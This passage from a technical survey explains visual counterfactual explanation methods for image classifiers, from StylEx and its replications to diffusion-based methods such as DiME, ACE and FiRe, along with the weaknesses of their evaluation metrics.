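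### Explaining one photograph

AttFind's list describes the classifier's behaviour over many images. To explain a single decision, StylEx tries the listed attributes on the photograph in question.

The simpler strategy, independent selection, changes each attribute separately and shows the few that affect the score most. Lang and colleagues applied it to a classifier that judges whether a person looks old or young. For one man's portrait, the five strongest attributes differed from those with the largest average effect. When van de Geijn and colleagues repeated the experiment, the five strongest were glasses, white hair, how much of the neck is covered, a receding hairline and shiny white hair. Neck coverage and the hairline are not among the eight attributes that Lang and colleagues list for the classifier as a whole.

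Subset selection is for decisions that no single attribute can change. It starts with the most influential change, then keeps adding the change that increases the effect most until the classifier's decision changes. Ten attributes have 1,024 possible combinations, but this search tries at most 55. In one example, three changes to a picture of a leaf each had only a small effect on the probability of "healthy", but together they reversed the classification.

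Both strategies can miss attributes that substitute for each other, as the two pixels of the image (1, 1) do. If a cat's ears and whiskers were interchangeable to a classifier, independent selection would show no effect for either. In subset selection, picking either one first would also gain nothing, unless changes to other attributes had already lowered the score enough for them to matter.

### Attributes found and decisions flipped

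Lang and colleagues tested StylEx on seven classifiers, all compact MobileNets with at least 95% accuracy. The top attributes were mostly easy to name. For the cat and dog classifier, they were an open mouth, dropped or pointed ears, and eye circumference and shape. For a classifier that judges gender from faces, they began with stubble, a moustache and lipstick. For a classifier that distinguishes 200 bird species, the first attributes for Brewer's blackbird were a black belly, black upper parts and a solid wing pattern, all of which appear in the dataset's list of bird features.

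An open mouth has nothing to do with whether an animal is a cat or a dog, but the dogs in the training photographs may have had their mouths open more often. Lang and colleagues stress that StylEx explains what the classifier has learned, including its biases, and that changing an attribute doesn't necessarily change the true label.

To test whether the attributes could account for the classifier's decisions, they changed up to ten of the top attributes in each of 1,000 randomly chosen images and measured the flip rate, the share of images whose predicted class changed. They compared StylEx with Wu and colleagues' method of choosing coordinates in a standard StyleGAN2, and with AttFind run on a generator trained without the classifier.

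| Classifier | StylEx | AttFind without classifier in training | Wu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Wild cat species | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Cats or dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |

The comparison with Wu and colleagues favors StylEx, because their method was never meant to explain a classifier. It picks coordinates by their relation to labels, while AttFind picks them by nearly the same quantity that the test then measures. The middle column is more useful because it separates the effect of the AttFind search from that of training with the classifier. On faces, the search accounts for almost all of the effect, and the training adds less than one percentage point. On leaves, wild cats and retinas,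 the training makes a large difference.

Changing ten attributes reversed only a quarter of the classifier's decisions about cats and dogs. Lang and colleagues blame the large visual differences between the two animals and report that changing 40 attributes flipped the decision for 94% of the images. This confirms that the attributes influence the classifier, but an explanation with 40 parts is hard to take in, and changing that many comes close to changing everything at once, which StylEx was supposed to avoid.

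### Why the retina generator drew only healthy eyes

The retina classifier detects diabetic macular edema, a swelling at the back of the eye, from photographs of the retina. When Lang and colleagues trained the generator without the classifier, all its images looked healthy. The classifier assigned them all the same label, and changing a style coordinate could not change it, so the flip rate had to be zero.

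This can happen because the discriminator does not penalise a healthy retina, which is perfectly realistic, and the reconstruction loss penalises a missing lesion only slightly. A spot of 10 by 10 pixels covers about 0.15% of a 256 by 256 image. If the generator leaves it out and those pixels are wrong by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average pixel error rises by less than 0.0005. A faint blur that put every pixel off by 0.02 would raise it over 40 times as much. Training therefore improves overall sharpness long before the generator learns to reproduce the spot.

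The classifier loss reverses these priorities. Suppose that the classifier gives the original a 95% probability of disease and the copy without its spot only 5%. The loss is then

0.05·ln(0.05/0.95) + 0.95·ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.65

which is far more than the pixel error from the missing spot. To bring this loss down, the generator has to reproduce whatever the classifier responds to. After this training, the top attributes were ones that Lang and colleagues could match to known signs of the disease.

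This experiment removed both the classifier loss and the appended classifier output, so the results do not show how much each contributes or whether one alone would have been enough. The calculation above suggests that the loss matters more, since without it the generator can ignore the appended numbers.

### Whether people recognise the attributes

An attribute explains little if people can't tell what it is. Lang and colleagues tested this with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers saw two animations of the same attribute changing in different pictures, then chose which of two further animations showed the same change, so guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the share of correct answers for the top six attributes.

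| Classifier | Wu and colleagues' attributes | StylEx attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 78.3% | 96.0% |
| Perceived age | 85.0% | 98.3% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.0% | 91.6% |
| Cats or dogs | 65.0% | 93.3% |

On leaves, people recognised the attributes from both methods about equally well, but changing Wu and colleagues' attributes reversed only 14.6% of the classifier's decisions. A method has to do well on both tests, because people can recognise an attribute that has little effect on the classifier.

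In another task, different workers used one to four words to describe the most prominent change. All six who saw one of the age attributes used the word "glasses", and the descriptions all had a word in common for every StylEx coordinate except one. With Wu and colleagues' coordinates, this happened less than half the time.

The sample answers in the *Explaining in Style* supplement also show how little this task requires. For one attribute, one worker wrote "thicker eyebrows" and another wrote "eyebrows get thinner". The analysis counted these as agreement because both mention eyebrows, even though they describe opposite changes. Nobody asked the workers what the classifier would do when the eyebrows changed. The study is good evidence that StylEx's attributes are distinct and visible, but it doesn't show whether people who have seen them can predict the classifier's decisions.

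### The comparison with heatmaps

The paper compares StylEx with saliency maps in a single figure, which shows a Grad-CAM heatmap, a GANalyze result and StylEx's images side by side for a classifier that tells lions from cheetahs. The heatmap marks an area, GANalyze changes all the relevant properties together, and StylEx changes one attribute at a time in separate images. Alongside the figure, the paper argues that a heatmap can show where to change an image but not how.

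Everything else that Lang and colleagues measured compares versions of StyleSpace with each other. Neither the flip rates nor the identification task involved saliency maps, and no participant used one. Van de Geijn and colleagues also note that the paper compares StylEx only with StyleGAN2 models. Lang and colleagues explain that no earlier method had produced counterfactuals with several attributes for real images, so they had no direct comparison.

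That is a fair reason to leave heatmaps out of the flip rates, since a heatmap doesn't alter the image and so can't flip the classifier's answer. It is less convincing for the user study. Lang and colleagues could have shown heatmaps to one group and StylEx's animations to another, then asked both to predict the classifier's answers on new images. Without such an experiment, the case that StylEx explains more than a saliency map rests on the argument and one example. The argument is good for properties like eye size, but it doesn't show how much people gain from StylEx in practice.

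### Two replications

Lang and colleagues released a notebook with the AttFind code and one trained model, for perceived age. They could not release their training code because it depended on internal software. Two groups of students and researchers in the Netherlands tried to replicate the work, and their papers appeared under the same title in the same 2022 journal issue.

Van de Geijn and colleagues rebuilt the networks in PyTorch, a different programming framework, and loaded the released weights into them. AttFind then found the same top attributes for the age classifier: skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, glasses and hair colour. But for one face, the StylEx paper reports a probability of 17%, while both the rebuilt classifier and the one in the released notebook gave 39%.

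They also repeated both user studies with 30 people each. Participants identified the attributes correctly 94% of the time for perceived gender and 97.8% for perceived age, very close to the original figures. The gender study used animations from the rebuilt model, but the age study used the original animations, so it confirms that people can recognise those particular attributes. In the verbal task, 93% of participants mentioned a moustache where there was one to notice, but only 37% agreed on a word for the attribute that changes skin tone.

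Van de Geijn and colleagues had more trouble training StylEx. They trained a small version on handwritten 8s and 9s at 32 by 32 pixels, which took nine hours on one graphics processor. The reconstruction error often got stuck, and some runs never recovered. In the successful run they show, the classifier labeled every image an 8, so the generator had in effect trained without a classifier. They did not have time to test StylEx's central claim, that training with the classifier fills StyleSpace with the attributes the classifier uses. They also could not reproduce the results for the other classifiers, for which no trained models were available.

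Van der Vleuten, Radusinović and colleagues (2022) got further with training, writing their own code and training models on three datasets at reduced resolution. In a study with 54 participants, the team found the attributes distinct, sufficient to change decisions and identifiable by people "to a certain degree". They regard this as support for the original claims but caution that the results are not directly comparable because their images were much smaller and of poorer quality.

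They also measured the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones and is lower when the two are more alike. FID rose with the number of attributes changed, so counterfactuals with more edits tended to be less realistic. This is a drawback for the cat and dog classifier, where it took 40 changes to flip the decision on nearly all the images.

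Together, the replications solidly support AttFind and the user study. The evidence for classifier-specific training is weaker and comes mostly from the original experiments.

### Narrow domains and retraining

Each dataset in the StylEx experiments contains one kind of picture, such as faces, leaves or retinas, which makes the images much easier to generate. In a street scene, the classifier's decision may depend on the position of each of many objects. StyleSpace is poorly suited to changing these positions, because a style coordinate strengthens or weakens a feature map over the whole picture and can't naturally be used to move a single car.

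Zemni, Chen and colleagues, in *OCTET*, replaced StyleGAN2 with BlobGAN, a generator that first lays out a scene as a set of ellipses, or "blobs". Each blob has a position, a size, a shape and an angle, plus a list of numbers for its appearance, and after training the blobs tend to correspond to objects. To explain a decision about a photograph, OCTET first finds blobs that reproduce it. It then adjusts them to minimise

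L_decision + λ·(sum over blobs k of ‖φ_k − φ_k^q‖₁ + ‖ψ_k − ψ_k^q‖₁)

where φ_k is the layout of blob k, ψ_k its appearance, and q marks the values for the original photograph. L_decision is small when the classifier gives the requested answer. A penalty on absolute differences favours changing a few blobs and leaving the others alone, so the result may be a single car that has moved closer.

When OCTET reconstructs a photograph, it also keeps the classifier's internal activations close to those for the original. StylEx's classifier loss has a similar purpose, but OCTET uses the classifier only after the generator is trained, so the same generator can serve several classifiers. A user can also restrict the search to certain objects. In one scene, adding another vehicle with its brake lights on led the classifier to predict that the car could stop, a dependence that Zemni and colleagues had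 not expected.

OCTET's user study tested whether its counterfactual images help people understand a classifier. The classifier decides whether a car may turn right, and it was deliberately trained with a flaw so that cars on the left could also affect its answer. Twenty participants saw photographs, the classifier's decisions and the counterfactuals, while another twenty saw only the photographs and decisions. On new photographs, participants who had seen counterfactuals predicted the classifier's answer correctly 70% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the others. When asked to describe the classifier, 65% of those who had seen counterfactuals mentioned the left side, and nobody in the other group did.

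The groups were small, and the study compared OCTET only with no explanation, so it can't show whether a heatmap would have helped as much. A third of participants missed the flaw even though they had seen counterfactuals for the same classifier.

Training time is the other main obstacle. Lang and colleagues told van de Geijn and colleagues that StylEx took about a week to train on eight graphics processors. A new kind of picture needs a new generator, and so does a new classifier for the same pictures, because the appended output and the classifier loss tie the generator to one classifier. Comparing five versions of a classifier would take about five weeks on the same equipment. Faces may be an exception, since a generator trained without the classifier did almost as well on flip rates and could presumably be shared between classifiers.

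In *Linking in Style*, Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube avoid the retraining by connecting an existing classifier to an existing generator. They use StyleGAN-XL, a larger relative of StyleGAN2 trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so their method is not limited to one kind of picture either. They generate images from known lists w, run them through the classifier and record the activations of its next-to-last layer. They then fit a linear regression that predicts w from the activations. The fit takes little compute, and the method worked for four classifiers with the same generator.

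With this link, one can change the activation of a single unit in the classifier and generate an image that shows the effect. Wehrheim and colleagues also search for the smallest shift in the activations that leads to another class, and different starting points give different counterfactuals. Some properties, such as a dog's tongue, depended on only a few units, while others, such as the appearance of the head, were spread over many. The method therefore doesn't always have the advantage of StyleSpace, that changing one unit changes one attribute.

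The link also can't expand what the generator is able to draw. If the generator has never learned to draw a small lesion, as happened with the retinas, a classifier that depends on the lesion will produce activations with no matching picture. Lang and colleagues' demanding training is still the more promising choice when the decision depends on fine details that a general-purpose generator leaves out.

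## Counterfactual images from diffusion models

*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) turned to diffusion models because StylEx was limited to narrow domains and needed a new generator for every classifier. Nobody had shown that StylEx worked on ImageNet, where hundreds of classes each need their own attributes. GANs could generate ImageNet images, as BigGAN did for GANalyze, but explaining a particular photograph also requires a generator that can reproduce it.

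Diffusion models, which make images by removing noise step by step, help with both problems. The process can start from a noisy copy of the photograph, which preserves much of the original without needing an encoder to compress it into a short list of numbers. The diffusion model is also trained without the classifier. In *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022) trained one model on unlabelled images and used the classifier only to guide it when producing an explanation. They add that diffusion models are more stable to train than GANs and cover more of the variety in their training data.

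### Steering the removal of noise

A diffusion model learns to reverse a fixed way of spoiling images. At noise level t, the spoiled image is

z_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε

where x is the photograph, ε is Gaussian noise, and α_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t grows. With α_t = 0.64, a pixel of 0.5 that receives a noise value of 1 becomes 0.8·0.5 + 0.6·1 = 1. A network learns to estimate the noise from z_t alone. Rearranging the formula turns its estimate ε̂ into an estimate of the clean image:

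x̂ = (z_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε̂) / √α_t

If the network estimates the noise as 0.9, the pixel's estimated value is (1 − 0.54)/0.8 = 0.575. Such one-step estimates are poor when there is a lot of noise, so the model usually removes the noise in small steps. At each step it draws a slightly less noisy image z_(t−1) from a normal distribution whose mean μ and variance Σ it computes from z_t.

A counterfactual method changes this process as follows:

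1. Add noise to the photograph up to an intermediate level, so that the layout survives but the details can change.
2. Before each denoising step, calculate which change to the noisy image would raise the probability of the target class and which would bring the result closer to the photograph.
3. Move the mean of the next step in that direction and draw the next image.
4. Repeat until no noise is left, then run the classifier on the result.

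The moved mean is

μ(z_t) − Σ(z_t) · ∇[λ_c · L_class + λ_d · d(x̂, x)]

where the gradient is with respect to z_t, L_class is small when the classifier gives the target class a high probability, d is a distance, and the two λs are weights. The bracket is close to Wachter and colleagues' original formula. The difference is that every step also moves the image towards what the diffusion model has learned about real pictures.

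### Why the classifier's gradient is a problem

An ordinary classifier is trained on clean photographs, so its gradient on a noisy one is a poor guide. When Jeanneret and colleagues applied the classifier directly to noisy images of faces, only 19.7% of the results had the target class, compared with 8.6% with no steering. Using the gradient at the original photograph throughout raised the share with the target class to 70.0%, but the images were much less realistic, with an FID of about 99 compared with about 50 for the other variants.

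Clean images cause a different problem, because an ordinary classifier's gradient on them tends to lead to adversarial examples. Augustin and colleagues steered a diffusion model with a Swin transformer, a standard ImageNet classifier, using the one-step estimate x̂. In one example, the classifier was 99% confident that a ladybug had become a weevil, though the picture had hardly changed. The diffusion model alone evidently did not prevent this.

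### DiME: denoising fully at every step

DiME, the method of Jeanneret and colleagues, gives the classifier a properly clean image. Before each guided step, it runs the ordinary denoising process from the current noisy image to the end and applies the classifier to the result, x_t. It then needs the gradient with respect to z_t. Backpropagating through all the denoising steps would take too much memory, so DiME uses the noising formula, in which a change of 1 in z_t corresponds to a change of 1/√α_t in the clean image:

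gradient for z_t ≈ (gradient for x_t) / √α_t

With α_t = 0.64, this multiplies the gradient by 1.25.

DiME raised the flip rate to 97.9% in the same test, but it is slow. It starts at step 60 of 200, so the inner runs for one explanation take 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 passes through the diffusion network, close to the roughly 1,800 that Jeanneret and colleagues report. FastDiME later replaced the inner runs with the one-step estimate, which is faster but less accurate.

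On smiles in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, DiME had an FID of 3.17 (lower is better), compared with 29.4 for the latent-code method DiVE. Jeanneret and colleagues attribute this partly to never fully destroying the photograph with noise. DiME still failed to reproduce the exact shape of hands and pendants, so some differences between the original and the counterfactual don't come from the classifier.

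### DVCE: a second, robust classifier

Adversarial training makes a classifier's gradients more meaningful but usually lowers its accuracy. DVCE, the method of Augustin and colleagues, leaves the original classifier unchanged and adds a robust one to help. If the two classifiers' gradients are at most 30° apart, DVCE uses the robust gradient. Otherwise, it uses the direction closest to the robust gradient that is 30° from the original classifier's gradient.

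Suppose the classifier's gradient is (1, 0) and the robust model's is (0, 1). DVCE then moves in the direction (0.87, 0.5). A small step in DVCE's direction raises the classifier's score whenever the two gradients are less than 120° apart, as they are here.

The robust helper classifier may be responsible for much of what the striking ImageNet images show. In an image with thousands of pixels, a meaningless gradient is nearly perpendicular to the robust one, so the example above applies almost exactly. The robust classifier contributes the 0.5, and the diffusion model can remove most of the rest as noise. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) confirms that the projection can supply meaningful directions even for a classifier with random weights, so a viewer could easily credit an untrained network with knowledge of the target class.

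Augustin and colleagues compared DVCE with its rivals on a robust classifier, for which it doesn't need the helper classifier, so their results don't show how well it works with the helper. DVCE had a better FID, 17.6 against 25.6 for a method that searches near the image without a generative model. Twenty people judged the changes meaningful in 62.0% of DVCE's images and 48.4% of the other method's.

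### ACE: an adversarial attack through a filter

ACE starts with an adversarial attack and makes it harder for the attack to succeed invisibly. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, define a filter F that adds some noise to an image and removes it again with a diffusion model. They then search for an image x' that minimises

L_class(F(x')) + λ_d · d(x', x)

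An invisible pattern will probably not survive ACE's diffusion filter, so the attack has to produce a change that does. The gradient must pass back through the whole filter, so ACE uses only five denoising steps on CelebA. With 50 attack updates, that makes about 250 forward passes, far fewer than DiME needs. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025), which deals with networks that output a number instead of a class, notes that ACE requires no change to the network it explains.

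The filter can also change features unrelated to the decision, such as a person's hair when the target is a smile. ACE therefore has a second stage, which compares the altered image with the original, marks the areas that differ most, and denoises again. This stage uses a technique called RePaint, which replaces everything outside the marked areas with an equally noisy copy of the original at every step. The final image therefore matches the original outside those areas.

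### LDCE: agreement between two gradients

LDCE, which Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, needs neither a robust classifier nor a diffusion model trained on the classifier's own kind of data. It uses a large existing model, such as a version of Stable Diffusion, which works on a compressed version of the image and accepts a class name or text. Such a model contains an implicit classifier, because Bayes' rule gives

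∇ log p(class | x) = ∇ log p(x | class) − ∇ log p(x)

The right-hand side is, up to a factor, the difference between the model's noise estimates with and without the class name.

LDCE divides the compressed image into patches and compares the explained classifier's gradient with the other model's in each patch. It keeps the classifier's gradient in patches where the angle between the two is below a threshold and sets it to zero in the rest. Unlike DVCE's projection, this never adds the other model's gradient. The unconditional part of the diffusion model still shapes the image, as it must in any of these methods.

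Farid and colleagues applied LDCE to four classifiers trained in different ways. LDCE's filter could hide a spurious cue. For example, a classifier might recognise horses by a source tag that the diffusion model doesn't associate with the word "horse". The two models' gradients would then probably disagree in the corner with the tag, and LDCE would discard the evidence that an auditor was looking for.

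*DocVCE* (Saifullah, Agne et al., 2025) uses the same filter for scanned documents, after direct steering produced adversarial examples. Document classifiers often respond to layout and fonts, so the edits spread over the whole page. *DocVCE* therefore checks the altered page patch by patch and restores the original wherever the change isn't needed to reach the target class.

All these methods try to keep the search among realistic images. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that this is not enough, because a classifier's score can have accidental local bumps even along realistic changes. Their method, SCE, trains a smoother copy of the classifier and follows the copy's gradient, but stops only when the original classifier changes its decision.

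### Using a saliency map to choose the region

ACE makes an edit and then selects which areas may change, while other methods select the areas first. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) selects small regions that matter to the classifier's decision and lets the diffusion model change only those, which also keeps adversarial gradients in the background out of the search.

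Sobieski and colleagues took a similar approach in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations through Region Constraint* (2025), which introduced the RCSB method. According to *Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation* (2026), they sum a gradient-based saliency map over the blocks of a grid and select blocks up to a set total area. The saliency map shows where the classifier is sensitive, and the counterfactual image shows what would have to change there.

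*Simple Localized Counterfactuals* does without a diffusion model. It edits the compressed image of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress pictures and restore them. A first, rough edit of at most 25 steps serves only to collect gradients, which become a soft mask after smoothing and thresholding. A second edit then changes the image inside the mask. The paper tested different masks on 100 ImageNet photographs of zebras and sorrel horses:

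| What the method edits | Mask | FID | COUT | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | none | 82.7 | 0.51 | 99% |
| Pixels | Integrated Gradients | 26.8 | 0.07 | 95% |
| Compressed image | none | 70.1 | 0.56 | 100% |
| Compressed image | Integrated Gradients | 60.2 | 0.53 | 100% |
| Compressed image | gradients from the first edit | 48.6 | 0.81 | 99% |

COUT is higher when a small edit changes the class probabilities a lot. Masks improved the FID in every case, but the best FID came from pixel edits with a COUT of almost zero, and the paper describes pixel edits as full of artefacts. Images can get a good FID because little in them has changed.

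Farid and colleagues had found that a gradient search in an autoencoder's compressed images produced only invisible, adversarial changes, but this paper's method added stripes to sorrels. The two methods use different autoencoders, and the later one also adds a small disturbance to the masked area, so it is hard to say why the results differ.

A counterfactual restricted to a region selected by a saliency map depends on that map being right. If the map misses a cue, the edit can't reveal it, and nothing in the edited image shows that a cue was missed. A second counterfactual made without the mask is a useful check, and any region it changes that the map left out is worth examining.

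### FiRe and the scores in 2026

FiRe, which Zeng, Guo and colleagues presented in August 2026, builds on MaskDiME, a method from earlier that year that computes a new mask from the classifier's gradients at each denoising step. FiRe adds a moderate amount of noise once, then improves the same noisy image up to 15 times instead of moving from high noise to low noise. After each update, a network called Pixel Mean Flow predicts a clean image in one step, so the classifier gets a usable image without DiME's long inner runs.

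At each update FiRe computes a SmoothGrad map from 20 noisy copies of the current image. It keeps the highest-scoring pixels (5% for smiles, 12% for age), discards all but the largest connected patch, and enlarges that patch slightly. Any area chosen in an earlier update stays open to change. FiRe stops when the target class reaches a probability of 0.85, and it weakens the updates on the way there:

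strength at update k = η · k/14 · (0.85 − p)/0.85

Here p is the current probability of the target class and η is a constant. At update 7 with p = 0.425, the strength is a quarter of η. The first update (k = 0) instead uses 0.3·η.

Keeping only the largest patch could seriously limit an audit. If a classifier relied on both a horse and a source tag in the corner, FiRe might change only the horse. SmoothGrad also has the feature leakage that Shah and colleagues described, so the chosen patch may contain nothing the classifier used.

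The results are easiest to compare on CelebA-HQ, a set of 256 by 256 pixel face images, with one classifier for smiles and age. The numbers come from Zeng and colleagues and from *Simple Localized Counterfactuals*, which took most of its results for competing methods from earlier papers. The sFID is a version of the FID that compares the altered images with a separate set of photographs, so a method cannot score well just because most pixels are copied from the originals.

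| Method | Smile: FID | sFID | Flip rate | Age: FID | sFID | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME (2022) | 18.1 | 27.7 | 97.0% | 18.7 | 27.8 | 97.0% |
| ACE (2023) | 3.2 | 20.2 | 95.0% | 5.3 | 21.7 | 95.0% |
| LDCE with text (2023) | 13.6 | 25.8 | not reported | 14.2 | 25.6 | not reported |
| RCSB (2025) | 3.0 | 20.0 | 98.9% | 4.9 | 27.3 | 99.4% |
| *Simple Localized Counterfactuals* (2026) | 4.4 | 19.4 | 100.0% | 5.0 | 19.9 | 99.9% |
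| MaskDiME (2026) | 2.5 | 18.1 | 99.4% | 4.4 | 19.4 | 99.6% |
| FiRe (2026) | 2.0 | 17.9 | 99.9% | 3.0 | 18.6 | 99.9% |

FiRe has the best realism scores, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the measure. For smiles, its FID is one-ninth of DiME's, while its sFID is about two-thirds of DiME's. For age, RCSB is much better than DiME by FID but about the same by sFID. Nearly all the newer methods have flip rates above 99%, so flip rate no longer distinguishes them much. The next section covers what these scores miss.

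The flip rates of the older methods are also uncertain, despite being given to one decimal place. DiME flipped only 41% of decisions on these faces with its default settings, and ACE's developers got the 97.0% after strengthening DiME's loss. They wrote that ACE succeeded at least 95% of the time, which is probably where the 95.0% comes from. On the smaller CelebA images, however, Zeng and colleagues list flip rates of 84.3% for smiles and 77.5% for age for a version of ACE that penalises squared differences.

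FiRe's ablation suggests that limiting the edit matters more than the new way of denoising. With the fixed noise level but no mask, its FID for smiles was 19.1. Adding the mask lowered the FID to 4.0, weakening the updates then lowered it to 3.5, and stopping early lowered it to 2.0. Stopping early gives an image just past the point where the classifier's decision changes, which keeps the edit small but may make the change harder to recognise.

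Zeng and colleagues also tested FiRe on removing pacemakers from chest X-rays at 512 by 512 pixels. It changed the classifier's decision every time, and its FID was 17.4, compared with 22.0 for MaskDiME and 51.7 for DiME.

FiRe produced 1,000 counterfactuals of small CelebA faces in 6.37 minutes, or about 0.4 seconds each, roughly three times as fast as MaskDiME. That excludes 20.4 hours of training on four GPUs. Someone who already has a suitable diffusion model would have to explain about 100,000 faces before FiRe's speed made up for the training time. Unlike a StylEx generator, though, the trained network also works with other face classifiers.

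These comparable figures all come from images of faces and chest X-rays, although a main reason for adopting diffusion models was to handle varied photographs. On ImageNet, the papers used different classifiers, target classes and ways of calculating FID, so putting their results in one table would be misleading.

### What is lost against StylEx

People can name most of StylEx's attributes, and each attribute recurs across images, so someone can enlarge the pupils in a thousand cat photographs, change nothing else, and record how the classifier's score changes. Diffusion methods run a new search for each photograph and return only the edited image. If the edited face smiles but also has different wrinkles and brighter skin, the method doesn't show which change affected the classifier's score.

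Running the method again with fresh noise may produce a different edit. Jeanneret and colleagues count this as an advantage of DiME, since a decision can have several explanations. DiME's repeated results differed more from each other than DiVE's, with an average LPIPS distance of 0.213 compared with 0.044. But this variety makes it harder to tell whether the edits repeatedly change the same attribute.

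A high flip rate doesn't show which attribute caused the flip. FiRe's 99.9% flip rate on smiles comes from single edits in which everything inside the mask may change together. The masks narrow down the location, but several attributes can share a location, which is the same criticism made of heatmaps.

Some newer methods recover part of what StylEx offered. SCE blocks changes it has already used, so its second counterfactual for an image must change something else. It then groups similar changes across the whole dataset and ranks the groups. This is the nearest equivalent to AttFind's list, although a person still has to work out what each group has in common. *Simple Localized Counterfactuals* can add a penalty based on a sparse autoencoder, so that each edit alters few learned features. The penalty raised its COUT on CelebA-HQ from 0.79 to 0.88 for smiles but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.62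 for age. *CoLa-DCE* (2024) proposes using concepts to guide latent diffusion.

StylEx also trains its generator to preserve whatever the classifier responds to, and this determined whether the retinas it generated looked healthy or diseased. A diffusion model trained without the classifier is not trained to do this. It can keep a small lesion already in the photograph it starts from, but whether it can add one to a healthy eye depends on how well it has learned to draw lesions. A later section describes diffusion models trained on retinal images for this purpose.

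## Whether a counterfactual image reflects the classifier

Anyone can run the classifier on a counterfactual image and check the score. Vandenhende and colleagues therefore call counterfactual explanations faithful by design, unlike methods such as LIME, which approximate the classifier with a simpler model. They are right about the score, but people who compare the counterfactual with the original also conclude that the visible difference changed the score, which may be wrong. If a counterfactual shows a closed mouth and also contains faint noise, the classifier may have reacted only to the noise.

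### What the usual scores reward

Researchers mostly judge counterfactual images by some combination of five scores, and a misleading edit can do well on each of them.

| Score | What it measures | A misleading edit that scores well |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | share of images whose predicted class changes | invisible noise that changes the class |
| Closeness | pixel difference or LPIPS distance from the original | a 7 that still looks like a 7 but that the classifier calls a 9 |
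| Sparsity | how few attributes change | a slightly weaker smile, plus a missing watermark that is not on the list of attributes |
| Realism (FID) | similarity between the statistics of the edited images and real ones | a perfect photograph of a different person |
| Diversity | how much two counterfactuals for one image differ | two random changes that had nothing to do with the decision |

Sparsity and diversity require a list of attributes. In the 2025 paper that introduced SCE, the "smooth counterfactual explorer", Bender and colleagues run the original and the counterfactual through a separate network that scores 40 attributes of a face. If Δ is the list of changes in these scores, then

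sparsity = 1 − (average size of the other changes) / (size of the largest change)

diversity = 1 − cosine similarity of Δ_1 and Δ_2

where Δ_1 and Δ_2 come from two counterfactuals for the same photograph. Changes of 2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give a sparsity of 1 − 0.2/2 = 0.9. Two edits in the same direction have a diversity of 0, and two that change entirely different attributes have a diversity of 1.

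Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, looked for cases where the scores are misleading. They compared two counterfactuals that were meant to turn a handwritten 7 into a 9. The one that still looked like a 7 scored much better than the one that looked like a 9, because its distance was about ten times smaller. On handwritten digits, the plain gradient search of Wachter and colleagues had a better FID (50.2) than an invertible network (90.7), although the invertible network's digits were easier to recognise. On celebrity faces, FID ranked the same two methods correctly.

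An image that has hardly changed will score very well on closeness and realism. *Looking in the Mirror* (Chowdhury, Phan et al., 2025) compared seven sets of counterfactuals for handwritten digits. REVISE, an older method, had the best realism score (FID) and the smallest pixel distance, but only 2% of its images reached the target class.

Flip rate detects that failure but not this one. Suppose a classifier recognises smiles mostly by a copyright tag. A counterfactual method leaves the tag alone, closes the mouth a little and adds faint noise, which flips the decision. The new image stays close to the original, changes one attribute and looks real, so a viewer would conclude that the classifier relies on the mouth.

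### Noise that does the flipping

Bender and colleagues tested a similar case. They added a copyright tag to celebrity faces so that it correlated with the label "smiling", trained a classifier on these images, and made counterfactuals with four methods. To check whether a flip was adversarial, they trained a second network to imitate the classifier from a different random start. Adversarial noise often works on only one set of weights, so they measured the share of flips that also flipped the second network's prediction, which they call the non-adversarial rate.

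| Method | Smile: flip rate | Smile: non-adversarial | Smile with tag: flip rate | Smile with tag: non-adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 99.0% | 98.0% | 34.0% | 55.9% |
| DiME | 100.0% | 91.0% | 88.5% | 12.4% |
| FastDiME | 100.0% | 78.0% | 57.5% | 14.8% |
| SCE | 81.0% | 92.6% | 94.0% | 100.0% |

DiME has a respectable flip rate with the tag, but only about one attempt in nine produced a flip that carried over to the imitation. The older methods did well without the tag, so diffusion models don't always let noise through. They had trouble when the classifier had a shortcut, which is when people most need an explanation.

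Bender and colleagues blame the usual aims of counterfactual methods, which are a realistic image and a small change. They propose three other criteria, adapted from a 1993 list for expert systems by Swartout and Moore:

- Fidelity: the classifier responds strongly to a plausible change, and not because of an accidental bump in its score.
- Understandability: only a few meaningful features change.
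- Sufficiency: there are enough different counterfactuals to act on.

If a face is already on the border between "smiling" and "serious", for instance, the smallest change that flips the decision may be a faint mixture of unrelated pixels, but they would rather see a clear change to the mouth. They also prefer a crude picture that shows which features the classifier uses over a beautiful one that does not.

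For fidelity, SCE combines a diffusion model with a smoother copy of the classifier, trained on adversarially altered images and on blends of several images. For understandability, it ends every step by restoring the regions that don't need to change, whereas ACE does this only once, at the end. For sufficiency, it blocks the changes it has already used. On Square, an artificial dataset of grey squares on grey backgrounds, SCE flipped the classifier's prediction for every image, but for only 2% without the smoothing. Without the diffusion model, the non-adversarial rate fell from 96.1% to 41.4%.

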